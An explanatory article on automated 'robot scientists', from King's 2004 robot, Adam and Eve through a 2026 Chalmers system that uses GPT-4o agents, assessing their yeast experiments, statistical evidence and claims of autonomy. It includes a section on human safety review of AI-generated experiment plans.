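The group's main reply is that people provided no intellectual input after setting the system's scope and limitations. This reasonably describes the steps between a hypothesis and its result, and it distinguishes the system from ordinary laboratory robots, which follow a person's plan. But the scope already included much of the science, including the form of the hypotheses and how to test them. The abstract of *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation* is more precise about this than the announcement.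 It places the discoveries in a "user-defined hypothesis space" and says that language models automate only "parts of experimental design".

Brunnsåker and colleagues also reply that better equipment could remove the manual steps, and they are probably right. Carrying plates has little to do with whether a system can do science. Automating that work would make the system faster, but it would not make its predictions more accurate or help it learn from them.

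Their third reply is that failed predictions are informative. The lysine result supports this, although people rather than the system recognised what was interesting about it. Failures would be evidence of the system's autonomy if the system itself used them to improve its predictions.

Tiukova compares the development to self-driving cars. In those terms, people chose the region and the type of road, the car picked a route, and someone checked the route before each trip. This is an advance on a car that needs a driver, but "autonomous" suggests more independence than that. The body of the announcement is closer to the paper than the headline is. In it, King says human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and ensuring ethical oversight.

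The wider debate about the term continues. One 2026 paper has the title *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*.

### Should a person approve every experiment?

Safety review was a modest task for the Chalmers experiments because the system worked with a harmless yeast, amino acids and dilute chemicals, and could use only compounds that people had put in stock. The same design could be much more dangerous in a laboratory that works with pathogens, toxins or explosive reagents.

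Brunnsåker and colleagues would like software to take over the review eventually. When they suggest this, they cite *Risks of AI scientists: prioritizing safeguarding over autonomy*, a 2025 paper by Tang and colleagues whose subtitle suggests different priorities.

In his thesis, Brunnsåker writes in the summary of the yeast study that the remaining human tasks are "easily automated if need be". But in the limitations chapter, he warns that a language model's plans need careful validation and often human oversight. He adds in the final pages that automation creates risks when nobody oversees the decisions of "opaque" models, and gives parts of this system as an example.

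The case for automating the review will become stronger as these systems produce more plans. One person can easily check eight plans. At ten minutes each, 1,933 plans would take 322 hours, or about eight working weeks, and a tired reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless plans may miss a dangerous one. Software doesn't tire, but it can make the same mistake every time, especially if the reviewing agent uses the same language model as the agent that wrote the plan.

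A laboratory could test an automated reviewer by giving it plans that experts have deliberately made dangerous. Even a perfect score would leave some uncertainty. If the reviewer catches all n dangerous plans, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate, m, comes from

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 / n

It would therefore have to catch 300 out of 300 to show that it misses fewer than about 1%. The test plans would also need to resemble the system's real mistakes, which are hard to know in advance.

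People could provide the ethical oversight King mentions without reading every plan. They could approve a set of chemicals, maximum doses and permitted combinations, and ordinary software could block anything outside those limits. The software should check the machine-readable instructions that GPT-4o produces from each plan, because the robots follow those instructions. A person would review only plans that involve a new chemical, a higher dose or an untested combination.

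## Adam: the first robot scientist and the missing yeast genes

King began trying to automate research in the late 1990s at the University of Wales in Aberystwyth. His group presented its first robot scientist in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). That system rediscovered what biologists already knew about a few yeast genes. In 2009 its successor, Adam, proposed and tested functions for genes whose functions biologists had not yet worked out. Both robots used an explicit model of yeast metabolism to form hypotheses, so each hypothesis specified a mechanism, unlike the Chalmers hypotheses.

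### A test with known answers

The first robot had to identify the enzymes encoded by eight yeast genes in the pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids tryptophan, tyrosine and phenylalanine. A strain without one of these genes cannot grow in a minimal medium, because it cannot make a compound it needs. It grows again if the medium supplies that compound, or something the cell can still convert into it. The additions that restore growth therefore show where the pathway is broken.

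The robot could add nine metabolites, one or two at a time. This gave 45 possible additions for each strain (9 single metabolites and 36 pairs), or 360 experiments in all. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, according to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, so the group limited the robot to five rounds, or about ten days.

King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, describe the model behind its reasoning. They wrote it in Prolog, a logic programming language, as a network in which metabolites are points and reactions are arrows between them. The model predicts that a strain will grow if, and only if, arrows lead from the compounds in the medium to all three amino acids. Deleting a gene removes the arrow for its enzyme. One branch of the pathway runs:

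chorismate → prephenate → phenylpyruvate → phenylalanine

If a strain grows only when the medium contains phenylpyruvate or phenylalanine, the broken step must be the one from prephenate to phenylpyruvate. If a later step were broken, adding phenylpyruvate would not restore growth. If a step before prephenate were broken, the cell would also lack tyrosine, which it makes from prephenate. The robot correctly assigned this step from prephenate to phenylpyruvate to the gene *PHA2*.

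### Abduction

The robot formed its hypotheses by abduction, reasoning from an observation to a fact that would explain it. King and colleagues start from the rule that a cell can make tryptophan if it grows in the minimal medium. It follows by deduction that a cell that cannot make tryptophan will not grow. If a cell does not grow, the abductive hypothesis is that it cannot make tryptophan. That hypothesis may be wrong, because the cell might lack tyrosine instead. Experiments therefore have to eliminate the wrong hypotheses.

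The rule search behind the 1,933 Chalmers hypotheses used induction, which looks for general patterns. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how this differs from abduction with ten yeast cultures that thrive in sugar solution and ten that die in plain water. Induction gives the law that yeast needs sugar. If another culture then thrives in an unknown liquid, abduction uses this law to infer the fact that the liquid contains sugar. But the law is false, since brewer's yeast can also live on ethanol, so the liquid may not contain sugar.

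### Choosing the next experiment

At the start, several enzymes could explain why a strain did not grow. The robot gave each hypothesis a probability and each experiment a price, the cost of its chemicals. It then looked for the cheapest way to eliminate all the hypotheses but one. Finding the best sequence of experiments takes far too much computation in general, so the software used an approximation:

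EC ≈ minₜ [Cₜ + p(t) × C̄ × J(H⁺) + (1 − p(t)) × C̄ × J(H⁻)]

J(H) = −Σ p(h) × ⌊log₂ p(h)⌋

EC is the expected cost of finishing the investigation, and Cₜ is the price of experiment t. The probability of growth, p(t), is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that predict it. H⁺ is the set of hypotheses that would remain if the strain grew, and H⁻ is the set that would remain if it didn't. C̄ is the average price of the remaining experiments. J is an estimate of how many more experiments the robot would need, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

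An invented example has eight equally likely hypotheses and an average price of £40. Experiment A costs £10, but growth would fit only one of the eight. Experiment B costs £20 and splits them four against four. A single surviving hypothesis needs no more experiments, four need about two, and seven need about three. The expected costs are therefore:

A: 10 + (1/8 × 40 × 0) + (7/8 × 40 × 3) = £115

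B: 20 + (1/2 × 40 × 2) + (1/2 × 40 × 2) = £100

The robot would choose B, although A is half the price. A strategy of always choosing the cheapest experiment would start with A.

In the laboratory, the robot's method cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The comparison with the cheapest-first strategy is a better measure of the method, because much of the hundredfold saving probably came from avoiding one chemical, phosphoenolpyruvate. It was one of the nine metabolites and cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. Because 9 of the 45 possible additions contained it, a random strategy would pick it about one time in five.

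The group also gave the task to people. Scientific American reported no significant difference between the robot and graduate students, and King and colleagues write that the robot did as well as the best human scientists they tested. The task was narrow, with a model of about ten reactions and a yes-or-no result from each experiment. Contamination and other problems made about 25% of the robot's growth readings unreliable.

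For five of the eight genes, the robot could not narrow the answer to a single enzyme. For example, it could not distinguish between three consecutive steps in making tryptophan because the laboratory had none of the compounds between them. The Chalmers system was similarly limited to compounds in stock when it chose aminoadipate.

People still moved the plates in and out of the incubators. King says in Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026) that the 2004 work automated the individual steps of research but not the whole cycle, and led to no new discoveries.

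### Adam and the orphan enzymes

Adam was a much larger machine, with a freezer full of yeast strains, three liquid-handling robots, three incubators and three robot arms. It could start about 1,000 growth experiments a day. Yong (2009) explains in *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist* that the name is "almost an acronym" for "A Discovery Machine" and also refers to the economist Adam Smith and the biblical Adam. The group first had Adam repeat the 2004 task without anyone carrying plates, and it did slightly better than the original robot.

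The group then gave Adam a problem with unknown answers. An orphan enzyme is one that biologists believe an organism has, because the reaction it catalyses seems to take place there, although they do not know which gene encodes it. Adam's model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, too many for the purely logical abduction of 2004. Its *Supporting Online Material* describes a different method:

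1. Find the reactions in the model that have no known gene.
2. Keep those whose removal should interfere with growth.
3. Look up the standard classification number of each missing enzyme.
4. Find genes in other organisms that encode enzymes with the same number.
5. Search the yeast genome for genes with similar sequences.
6. Hypothesise that these yeast genes encode the missing enzyme.

This is still abduction. If a yeast gene and a rat gene descend from the same ancestral gene and have kept its function, that would explain why their sequences are similar. But related genes often acquire different functions, so the similarity is only a clue that these two do the same thing.

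To test a hypothesis, Adam chose metabolites within two reactions of the missing enzyme. It grew the deletion strain and ordinary yeast, each with and without one of these metabolites. A 96-well plate held 24 cultures of each of the four combinations. If the hypothesis was right, the metabolite should change the growth of the deletion strain differently from that of ordinary yeast. This would be an interaction between the gene deletion and the metabolite. The Chalmers group later measured the same kind of interaction between a stressor and a supplement.

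Adam's software also measured the delay before growth, the maximum growth rate and the final density separately from each growth curve. The Chalmers group's area under the curve (AUC) combines all three in a single number.

### What the 20 hypotheses showed

In 2009 the group reported the results in *The Automation of Science*. Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes:

| Outcome | Hypotheses |
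|---|---|
| No earlier evidence, supported by growth data (p < 0.05) | 12 |
| No earlier evidence, not supported | 1 |
| Good evidence already in the literature | 6 |
| Probably wrong | 1 |

The six hypotheses with earlier evidence were on the list because Adam's database was incomplete. The group used them as a positive control, and Adam found significant evidence for five. The sixth, about *MEU1*, was correct but had a p-value of 0.14, so the method could miss a true hypothesis. In *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, a later article in Scientific American, King counts all 20 hypotheses as experimentally confirmed, which overstates the result.

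The hypothesis that was probably wrong is more worrying. Adam concluded that *BCY1* encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down glutamine. All 11 metabolites it tested affected yeast lacking the gene differently from ordinary yeast, with a p-value below 0.0001. But biologists already knew that *BCY1* helps control a protein kinase, which may be enough to explain the differences. Adam's model contained no such control mechanisms, so its software could not generate this explanation.

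The growth experiments therefore show that a gene affects how yeast responds to a metabolite, which is weaker than showing that it encodes a particular enzyme. Randomly chosen deletion strains would have been a useful further control. If many of these strains had also responded unusually to the metabolites, the 12 new results would be less convincing.

### One enzyme in full

The group checked one enzyme much more thoroughly. 2-aminoadipate aminotransferase catalyses the step of the lysine pathway that makes aminoadipate:

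2-oxoadipate + glutamate ⇌ aminoadipate + 2-oxoglutarate

Biologists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s because of its role in making antibiotics. It is also a possible target for antifungal drugs, since animals do not make lysine this way. By the 1960s, biologists had evidence that yeast has at least two versions of the enzyme. Finding the genes was difficult because enzymes of this type often act on several substances and yeast has many duplicated genes. If one copy is deleted, another can perform much of its function, so growth may change little.

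Adam's database contained only one gene for this enzyme, *Aadat* from the brown rat. A sequence search found three similar yeast genes: YER152C, *BNA3* and *ARO8*. Adam grew the three deletion strains with lysine, aminoadipate and saccharopine, and the results were consistent with all three hypotheses. The evidence was strongest for *ARO8* (p < 0.0001) and weaker for *BNA3* (p = 0.008) and YER152C (p = 0.03). The last two would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0025.

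The hand-run experiments are therefore important. Researchers purified the protein encoded by each gene and mixed it with aminoadipate and 2-oxoglutarate to run the reaction backwards. A working protein would produce glutamate, which a second enzyme would break down, producing NADPH. The researchers could detect the NADPH because it absorbs ultraviolet light. All three proteins were active. This is direct evidence that they can catalyse the reaction, but not that each does so to any great extent in a living cell.

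The researchers also deleted the genes in pairs. Yeast lacking both *ARO8* and *BNA3* died, which suggests that each gene can partly replace the other. Deleting YER152C and *ARO8* together had a larger effect than deleting either alone, but deleting YER152C and *BNA3* together had about the same effect as deleting *BNA3* alone. In the supplement, the researchers conclude that *ARO8* and *BNA3* encode the enzyme and that YER152C "probably" does.

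The database KEGG already listed *ARO8* as a gene for this enzyme, apparently because of a 1998 study, so the enzyme was not a true orphan. YER152C had no known function, but Aberystwyth University's *YER152C* (2008), a record of the group's literature check, includes a database note that its protein resembles the aminotransferases Aro8 and Aro9. The new findings were that YER152C and *BNA3*, which biologists knew for a related reaction, could also encode the enzyme.

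Later sources agree most clearly about *ARO8*. The Saccharomyces Genome Database includes a biochemical study that describes yeast's 2-aminoadipate transaminase as still unidentified and concludes that Aro8 should count as one. NCBI's *2-aminoadipate transaminase [Saccharomyces cerevisiae S288C]* now gives YER152C the same enzyme name, but that name may be based on the Adam study and so may not be independent confirmation. *Evolutionary origin and functional diversification of aminotransferases* adds *ARO9*, which was not among Adam's candidates. Its protein also works on aminoadipate and can compensate for the loss of *ARO8*.

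The group wrote that Adam's findings shed light on a 50-year-old puzzle and perhaps solved it. It is fair to say they shed light on it, but the suggestion that they solved it looks too strong, since a 2023 review, *Interconnected Set of Enzymes Provide Lysine Biosynthetic Intermediates and Ornithine Derivatives*, still calls the enzyme "poorly known" and counts two versions in yeast, not three.

### Was it a discovery, and was it science?

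In *First science discovery for robot* (2009), Aberystwyth University announced that Adam's creators believed it was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently. Critics questioned both the novelty and the word "scientist".

One objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's proposed computer could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Adam's answers were arguably implicit in the database and search procedure that people had given it. King replied with Alan Turing's argument that teachers do not get all the credit for their pupils' discoveries, so programmers should not get all the credit for what their machines find. He also called Adam's knowledge modest but not trivial.

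The objection has some merit for the hypotheses, because anyone with the rat gene and a sequence search could have produced the same three candidates. It is much weaker for the results, because Adam had to do an experiment to find out whether deleting YER152C would change how yeast responds to lysine, which the database could not show.

Outside experts disagreed about what to call the machine. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the robotic discovery of original scientific knowledge*, Duc Pham of Cardiff University compared it to "a junior lab assistant". Will Browne of the University of Reading considered the automated choice of experiments an important advance, but noted that people still had to choose the subject. *Researchers Wanted* (2009) reports that two computer scientists, David Waltz and Bruce Buchanan, also preferred to think of such systems as intelligent assistants.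 King accepted part of this criticism, since Adam often broke down and needed a technician, but he argued that its cycle of forming and testing hypotheses did not depend on human thought.

The physicists Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, and Elihu Abrahams raised a more fundamental objection in a letter to *Science*. They relied on Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, which solves problems within an accepted framework, and revolutionary science, which replaces the framework. They argued that normal science adds little to knowledge and that machines have no mechanism for doing revolutionary science.

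Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, including King, rejected both claims in their reply, *Make way for robot scientists* (2009). They wrote that calling normal science unimportant dismisses nearly all of science, and that the critics' failure to imagine a mechanism does not prove that none exists. They proposed that machines could improve gradually, as chess computers had done before reaching world championship level. They saw a similar continuum in science, from what robots could do in 2009 to the work of Darwin or Newton. They added that people and machines might together make a revolution that neither could make alone.

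The defence of normal science is convincing, since much of biology consists of finding out what particular genes do. The chess analogy is weaker. A chess program can play millions of games, each with a known result, whereas it may take decades to find out whether a new scientific framework is useful. King acknowledged in *Scientific American* that chess is a bounded, abstract world and that experiments make science harder to automate. But Anderson and Abrahams needed to show that something would stop the progress, and they did not. King was still making the chess argument in the 2026 interview.

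Another test of a discovery is whether other laboratories can repeat it. Two years after the 2009 paper, King wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody outside his group had tried to do so.

### From Adam to the Chalmers system

Adam had a higher success rate than the Chalmers system, but its predictions were less specific. Growth data supported 17 of Adam's 20 hypotheses, not counting the probable mistake about *BCY1*, compared with three of nine for the Chalmers system in 2026. Adam only had to predict that a metabolite would affect two strains differently, in either direction, while the Chalmers system had to predict whether growth would rise or fall. If any clear effect had counted as a success, the Chalmers system would have scored six out of nine.

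| | Adam | Chalmers system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of hypotheses | A model of metabolism and similar genes in other organisms | Patterns across thousands of deletion strains |
| Typical hypothesis | This gene encodes this enzyme | More of this amino acid changes resistance to this stressor |
| Design of experiments | Fixed programs | GPT-4o, with checks by software and a person |
| Moving plates | Robot arms | Partly people |
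| Growth curves | 26,495 | About 640 |

The Chalmers system's main advance over Adam is that it can investigate a wider range of questions. Adam could investigate only which gene encodes which enzyme. The Chalmers rule search could use records of any trait in its database, including resistance to caffeine or lithium, without a model of how these substances affect the cell. A language model also made it easier to turn varied hypotheses into laboratory plans, and the mass spectrometer measured what happened inside the cells. Adam had only growth curves, so people had to test its explanations by other means.

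The main loss compared with Adam is the mechanism. Adam's claim about YER152C specified a protein and a reaction, so researchers knew what to put in a test tube. The hypothesis about arginine and caffeine specifies neither, and the researchers had to suggest TORC1 afterwards. Gower and colleagues argue that Adam succeeded partly because its theory was small. The group left out many facts about yeast, which kept the reasoning manageable and limited the hypotheses to ones that the robot could test. It also meant that the true explanation could lie outside the model, as the *BCY1* case shows.

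The Chalmers system also lacks the 2004 robot's method of choosing experiments, which weighed information against cost. Adam did not use that method for the orphan enzymes either, and the supplement describes a simpler rule of testing nearby metabolites. The method would need changes to work at Chalmers, because it assumes that only one of a set of rival hypotheses is true. That is nearly the case for the possible functions of a deleted gene, but not for the 1,933 Chalmers hypotheses, since arginine could interact with caffeine, lithium, both or neither.

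That difference also affected how much the robots learned. In 2004 each result ruled out some of the remaining explanations and so helped determine the next experiment, for up to five rounds. In 2026 only one of the first seven experiments led the system to plan another.

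## Eve: from drug screening to models of yeast growth

King's second robot scientist, Eve, grew the yeast for the 2026 experiments, but his group originally built it to look for drugs. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) dates its installation to early 2009. The group first used Eve to search for treatments for malaria and other tropical diseases, and later to improve a computer model of how yeast switches from one food source to another. In both projects, software used the results of each round to choose the next experiments.

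### Yeast with parasite genes

Early drug discovery usually starts with an assay, a quick test of whether a compound might treat a disease. Robots run the assay on a library of thousands or even millions of compounds. The compounds that pass are called "hits". Some pass by mistake, so researchers retest the hits more carefully. They then look for a statistical relationship between the structure of the confirmed hits and their activity, and use it to design better compounds.

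Eve had a mode for each of these three stages. It could test more than 10,000 compounds a day, using sound waves to move tiny droplets of each compound into the wells. Eve could not make new compounds, so in the third mode it chose untested ones from its library.

*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) used yeast to stand in for both parasites and human patients. Many of its assays involved dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that cells need to make parts of their DNA. In one strain, the researchers replaced the yeast's own DHFR gene with the one from *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite that is hard to grow in a laboratory. A second strain had the gene from a drug-resistant form of the parasite, and a third had the human gene. Each strain made a fluorescent protein of a different colour, so Eve could grow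 all three in the same well and track them separately.

A compound passed if it met this condition:

slows the *P. vivax* strain AND slows the drug-resistant strain AND NOT slows the human strain

A general poison would fail the screen because it would slow the growth of all three strains. A compound that passed could still harm people by acting on something other than DHFR, so it would need further safety tests. Each assay took about one person-month to develop and cost about $15,000. The group made similar assays for two other enzymes and for the parasites that cause Chagas disease, African sleeping sickness, schistosomiasis and leishmaniasis.

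### Choosing which compounds to test

Eve's software represented each compound as a row of ones and zeros that recorded which short chains of linked atoms it contained. Ridge regression then predicted the compound's activity from this row and estimated the uncertainty of the prediction. Ridge regression is similar to the elastic net used for the 1,933 Chalmers hypotheses, but penalises only the squares of the coefficients.

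The software favoured compounds with a high predicted activity, a high uncertainty or both. Suppose compound A has a predicted activity of 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and compound B has a predicted activity of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.3. If the score is the sum of the two numbers, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.9, so Eve tests B. B might be highly active, and even a poor result would give the model more information than another test of a compound like A.

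Williams and colleagues ran this loop on the robot for three rounds. They trained the model on 4,800 compounds, and in each round Eve tested 96 of the remaining 9,600 at several concentrations. People defined the problem, maintained the robot and started some of the programs by hand.

Three rounds were too few to evaluate the method, so the researchers also simulated thousands. Eve had already tested all 14,400 compounds in the library, so the software could choose a compound and look up its result. They calculated the benefit of selective screening as

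benefit = cost saved on untested compounds − value of missed hits − cost of the learning rounds

Suppose that each test costs £2 and the software leaves out 8,000 compounds, saving £16,000. If it misses four hits worth £2,000 each and the learning rounds cost £3,000, the net benefit is £5,000. If each hit were worth £4,000, selective screening would lose £3,000.

In the simulation for *P. vivax* DHFR, it was best to test between a third and a half of the library. Selective screening was worthwhile under most of the costs Williams and colleagues tried, and they expect larger savings with larger libraries. This is good evidence that the software did better than testing everything in random order. But it may not have done better than a chemist, or than a simpler rule such as testing the most varied compounds first, which the researchers mention but did not try.

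They also accept that early screening is a small part of the cost of a new drug. They reply that failures in later trials are very hard to prevent because human biology is so complex, whereas existing technology could automate the early stages.

### TNP-470 and triclosan

Eve made its two best-known findings in its ordinary screening mode, not through selective screening. It tested a library of about 1,600 approved drugs, which the group considered too small for the learning method. The review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026) mentions Eve's machine learning and its malaria finding in the same sentence, so readers could think that one led to the other.

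The first finding concerned TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug. In tests on purified enzymes, 0.16 micromoles per litre (µM) halved the activity of *P. vivax* DHFR, whereas halving the activity of the human enzyme took more than 165 µM, about a thousand times as much. Other researchers had already shown that TNP-470 acts against malaria parasites through a different enzyme, and Eve identified DHFR as a second target. A drug with two targets could be useful because a parasite would probably have to change both to become resistant.

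The second finding concerned triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in some toothpastes. Biologists had known since 2001 that it stops *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, from multiplying in blood cells in the laboratory. They assumed that it blocked enoyl reductase, an enzyme for making fatty acids, as it does in bacteria. But the parasite needs that enzyme only in the liver, so triclosan had to be stopping it in the blood some other way.

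Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018), in *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target*, give four kinds of evidence that the other target is DHFR:

- **Yeast:** Triclosan slowed strains with the parasite's DHFR more than the strain with the human version. Eve confirmed this at several doses, and people confirmed it on agar plates.
- **Purified enzymes:** Halving the activity of *P. vivax* DHFR took 0.775 µM of triclosan, compared with 17.2 µM for human DHFR, a 22-fold difference.
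- **Living parasites:** *P. falciparum* tolerated triclosan better when the researchers gave it the human DHFR gene.
- **Computer simulation:** Triclosan appeared to bind more strongly to the parasite enzymes, at −7.24 to −7.56 kilocalories per mole, than to the human one, at −6.57.

The parasite experiment is the most convincing because it changes the proposed target inside the organism a drug would have to kill. The simulation adds little because its energy differences correspond to three to five times stronger binding, much less than the enzyme tests showed. The researchers could not purify stable DHFR from *P. falciparum*, so the enzyme tests and the parasite experiment used different species.

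Triclosan is still far from being a malaria drug. Earlier studies in mice gave contradictory results, and injections under the skin worked better than oral doses. Bilsland and colleagues suggest that chemists may need to modify the molecule so that it reaches the parasites and lasts longer in the body. *Contact-mediated triclosan delivery for transmission blocking of Plasmodium in Anopheles stephensi* (2026) describes another possible use. Mosquitoes that touched surfaces treated with high concentrations of triclosan had over 86% fewer rodent malaria parasites.

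### Yeast's change from sugar to alcohol

Eve's next project was about yeast itself. When yeast grows on glucose, it first ferments the sugar and releases ethanol, the alcohol in beer and wine. Once the glucose runs out, the yeast consumes the ethanol by respiration, which uses oxygen and takes place largely in its mitochondria. Biologists call this change the diauxic shift. On a growth curve, it separates a fast first phase from a slower second one.

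The shift requires the cell to change the activity of many genes and enzymes. It also interests cancer researchers, because many cancer cells ferment glucose even when they have enough oxygen for respiration.

Coutant, Roper and colleagues (2019), in *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning*, used Eve to improve a computer model of the shift. One part of the model covers the reactions of yeast metabolism. The other is a network of genes and proteins that activate or repress one another. In this network, the activity g of gene i at the next time step depends on the genes linked to it:

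gᵢ(t + 1) = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ gⱼ(t) + noise

Here bᵢ is a constant, and wᵢⱼ is positive if gene j activates gene i and negative if it represses it.

The starting network came from hundreds of published articles. Most of its links were reliable, but many were missing, and it predicted that almost every deletion strain would make the shift. Coutant and colleagues improved and tested the model in three cycles:

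1. Software added genes and links using existing data on gene activity. Eve then grew 192 deletion strains, and the new model predicted their growth significantly better than the original.
2. Software designed 80 experiments to improve the model, and the researchers chose another 80 at random from known regulatory genes. Eve ran both sets, which produced two revised models. Both predicted the growth of 281 test strains better than the model from the first cycle.
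3. Eve grew 81 strains for which the two revised models made the most different predictions. The model from the designed experiments was significantly more accurate.

One of the programs that designed experiments in the second cycle ran the model in two directions. It predicted each gene's activity over time, then worked backwards from the growth that Eve had measured to the activity that would best explain it. A large disagreement suggested that the model was wrong about the gene, so Eve grew a strain without it. If both estimates have the same standard deviation σ, the software's measure of disagreement simplifies to

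D = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two estimates. With σ = 1, estimates of 3 and 1 give a D of 2, while estimates of 3 and 2.5 give only 0.125. A second program chose genes on the boundary between groups that change in opposite directions during the shift.

The main strength of this study is its comparison with random experiments, which the 2026 study lacks. The comparison shows that the software's choices helped, at least for this model. The third cycle concentrated on strains where the models disagreed, which is an efficient way to find the better model but does not show how much better that model is on a typical strain.

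The final model had 298 genes and 1,760 interactions, which was 92 more genes (45%) and 1,048 more interactions (147%) than the original. The additions must have come from the existing data in the first cycle, not from Eve's experiments, because the software only removed links from the network after the second cycle's experiments. Eve's data helped decide which links to remove.

The additions included *TIS11*. The software treated it as a gene that controls other genes because part of its protein looks like a DNA-binding structure, but related proteins regulate RNA. Coutant and colleagues write that a human biologist would have left the gene out, and they consider its inclusion a useful hint that RNA processing matters in the shift. The inclusion could also be a mistake that happened to improve the predictions.

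### Looking inside the cells

Growth curves contain little information about what happens inside a cell. By 2023 Eve was at Chalmers, where the group combined it with metabolomics. In *High-throughput metabolomics for the design and validation of a diauxic shift model*, Brunnsåker, Reder and colleagues (2023) simulated the deletion of each of 682 regulatory genes with both the model from Coutant's first cycle and the one improved by designed experiments. They then chose the ten available strains for which the two models differed most in predicted growth after the diauxic shift.

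They measured the metabolites in these strains and a reference strain before and after the shift. Of 431 signals from the mass spectrometer, 215 changed at a threshold of p ≤ 0.1. Chance alone would produce about 43, so most of the changes were probably real. But the group could match only 24 of the 215 to known yeast metabolites in the KEGG database. Several of these that help cells cope with stress, including glutathione and spermidine, accumulated after the shift.

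The data also provided a new test of the models, which had never used metabolite measurements. For ten metabolites, the group compared each model's predicted changes between strains and phases with the measured changes. The improved model did better for six metabolites and worse for two. For the other two, leucine and uracil, neither model made any correct predictions. The improved model's highest score was 0.544, where 1 is perfect, and Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that neither model did very well.

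Part of the problem is that the models predict flows and the mass spectrometer measures amounts, a mismatch that also affects the 2026 hypotheses.

### The unknown gene YGR067C

The models disagreed most about YGR067C, a gene that still has only a catalogue number because nobody had established what it does. *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (Bjurström, Gower and colleagues, 2026) reports about 880 such genes among yeast's roughly 6,000.

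Part of the YGR067C protein resembles Adr1, which switches on genes for respiration during the diauxic shift. Other researchers had already found shortened versions of YGR067C in yeast that had evolved to live on methanol. The models had drawn attention to the gene, but it was Bjurström and colleagues who proposed, from these clues, that it switches on respiratory genes during the shift.

Eve grew a strain without YGR067C and a reference strain in a low-glucose medium. The researchers took samples after 12 hours, when the cells should have been using glucose, and after 24 hours, when they should have been using ethanol. Each culture was only 80 microlitres, so a liquid-handling robot combined 96 wells to make one sample. The researchers then measured gene activity and metabolite levels.

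After 12 hours, several groups of respiratory genes were less active in the strain without YGR067C. The affected genes were mainly for using ethanol rather than glucose. After 24 hours, there was little difference in gene activity, although some metabolites differed. Bjurström and colleagues therefore narrowed their hypothesis, proposing that YGR067C activates genes for consuming ethanol before the shift, while the cell still has glucose.

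The group did not measure glucose or ethanol, so it cannot rule out that the two strains were at different stages when it took the samples. However, the strain without YGR067C grew about 12% faster, so it should have run out of glucose and activated its respiratory genes sooner. These genes were less active instead, so a simple difference in timing is unlikely to explain the result. Bjurström and colleagues suggest that the strain grew faster because it used fewer resources to prepare its mitochondria.

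The group writes that YGR067C is less active in the ethanol phase, which would fit an early role, but the ratio printed beside this statement has the opposite sign. The group also did not restore the gene to the deletion strain to see whether the strain returned to normal. Another mutation in that strain could have caused the differences, so the researchers call the link to YGR067C "provisional".

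The study also tested two computer models, and both performed poorly. Neither model includes YGR067C, so the group simulated its loss 500 times, each time removing 5 to 12 respiratory reactions at random. One model correctly predicted the direction of change in gene activity for 23% of genes in the glucose phase and 19% in the ethanol phase. The other, a logical model called LGEM+, was correct for 2% in both phases. The group learned more from a simple list of respiratory genes in KEGG than from either model.

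### What the 2026 system took from Eve

The 2026 system uses Eve's incubator, shaker, plate reader and control software, but little of the software that earlier chose Eve's experiments:

| | 2015 drug screening | 2019 diauxic shift | 2026 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Strains with parasite or human genes | Deletion strains | One nearly normal strain |
| How software chose experiments | Predicted activity and uncertainty of compounds | Disagreement within the model, and patterns of gene regulation | Strength of links between traits and amino acids |
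| Main measurements | Fluorescence | Growth and glucose | Growth and metabolites |
| Model updated with new results | Yes | Yes | No, apart from one refinement |

Several other parts came from the group's more recent work. The group had already used the rule search to predict protein levels in 2024, and it developed AutonoMS and Genesis-DB for Eve's planned successor. The new parts are the GPT-4o agents, the link from rules to amino acids and the formal language for hypotheses. The group also connected the fast mass spectrometer to Eve's cultures, whereas the 2023 study used a slower instrument that first separated each sample in a column.

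Unlike Eve's earlier software, the 2026 system does not estimate where a new result would be most informative. The 2019 approach of choosing experiments for which rival models predict different results could still help with the 1,933 hypotheses.

### Genesis

Eve's planned successor, Genesis, is meant to run far more experiments at once. According to Space Daily's *Wikswo and VIIBRE team on track to build third-gen self-driving lab*, King recruited the American researcher John Wikswo in 2020 to adapt a device Wikswo had developed for mixing tiny amounts of liquid. Genesis is planned to have about 1,000 miniature culture vessels, in 21 units of 48, whereas most biology laboratories have fewer than ten comparable ones.

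Each vessel can work as a chemostat, in which fresh medium flows in and culture flows out at the same rate. The cells settle at a growth rate of

μ = F / V

where F is the flow and V is the volume. With a flow of 0.2 millilitres an hour through a 1-millilitre vessel, μ is 0.2 per hour and the population doubles about every 3.5 hours. Researchers can therefore compare stressed and unstressed cells at the same growth rate. In the 2026 experiments, a stressor also slowed growth, which can itself change a cell's metabolites. A chemostat is unsuitable for studying the diauxic shift because it holds conditions steady, but the vessels can also run ordinary cultures.

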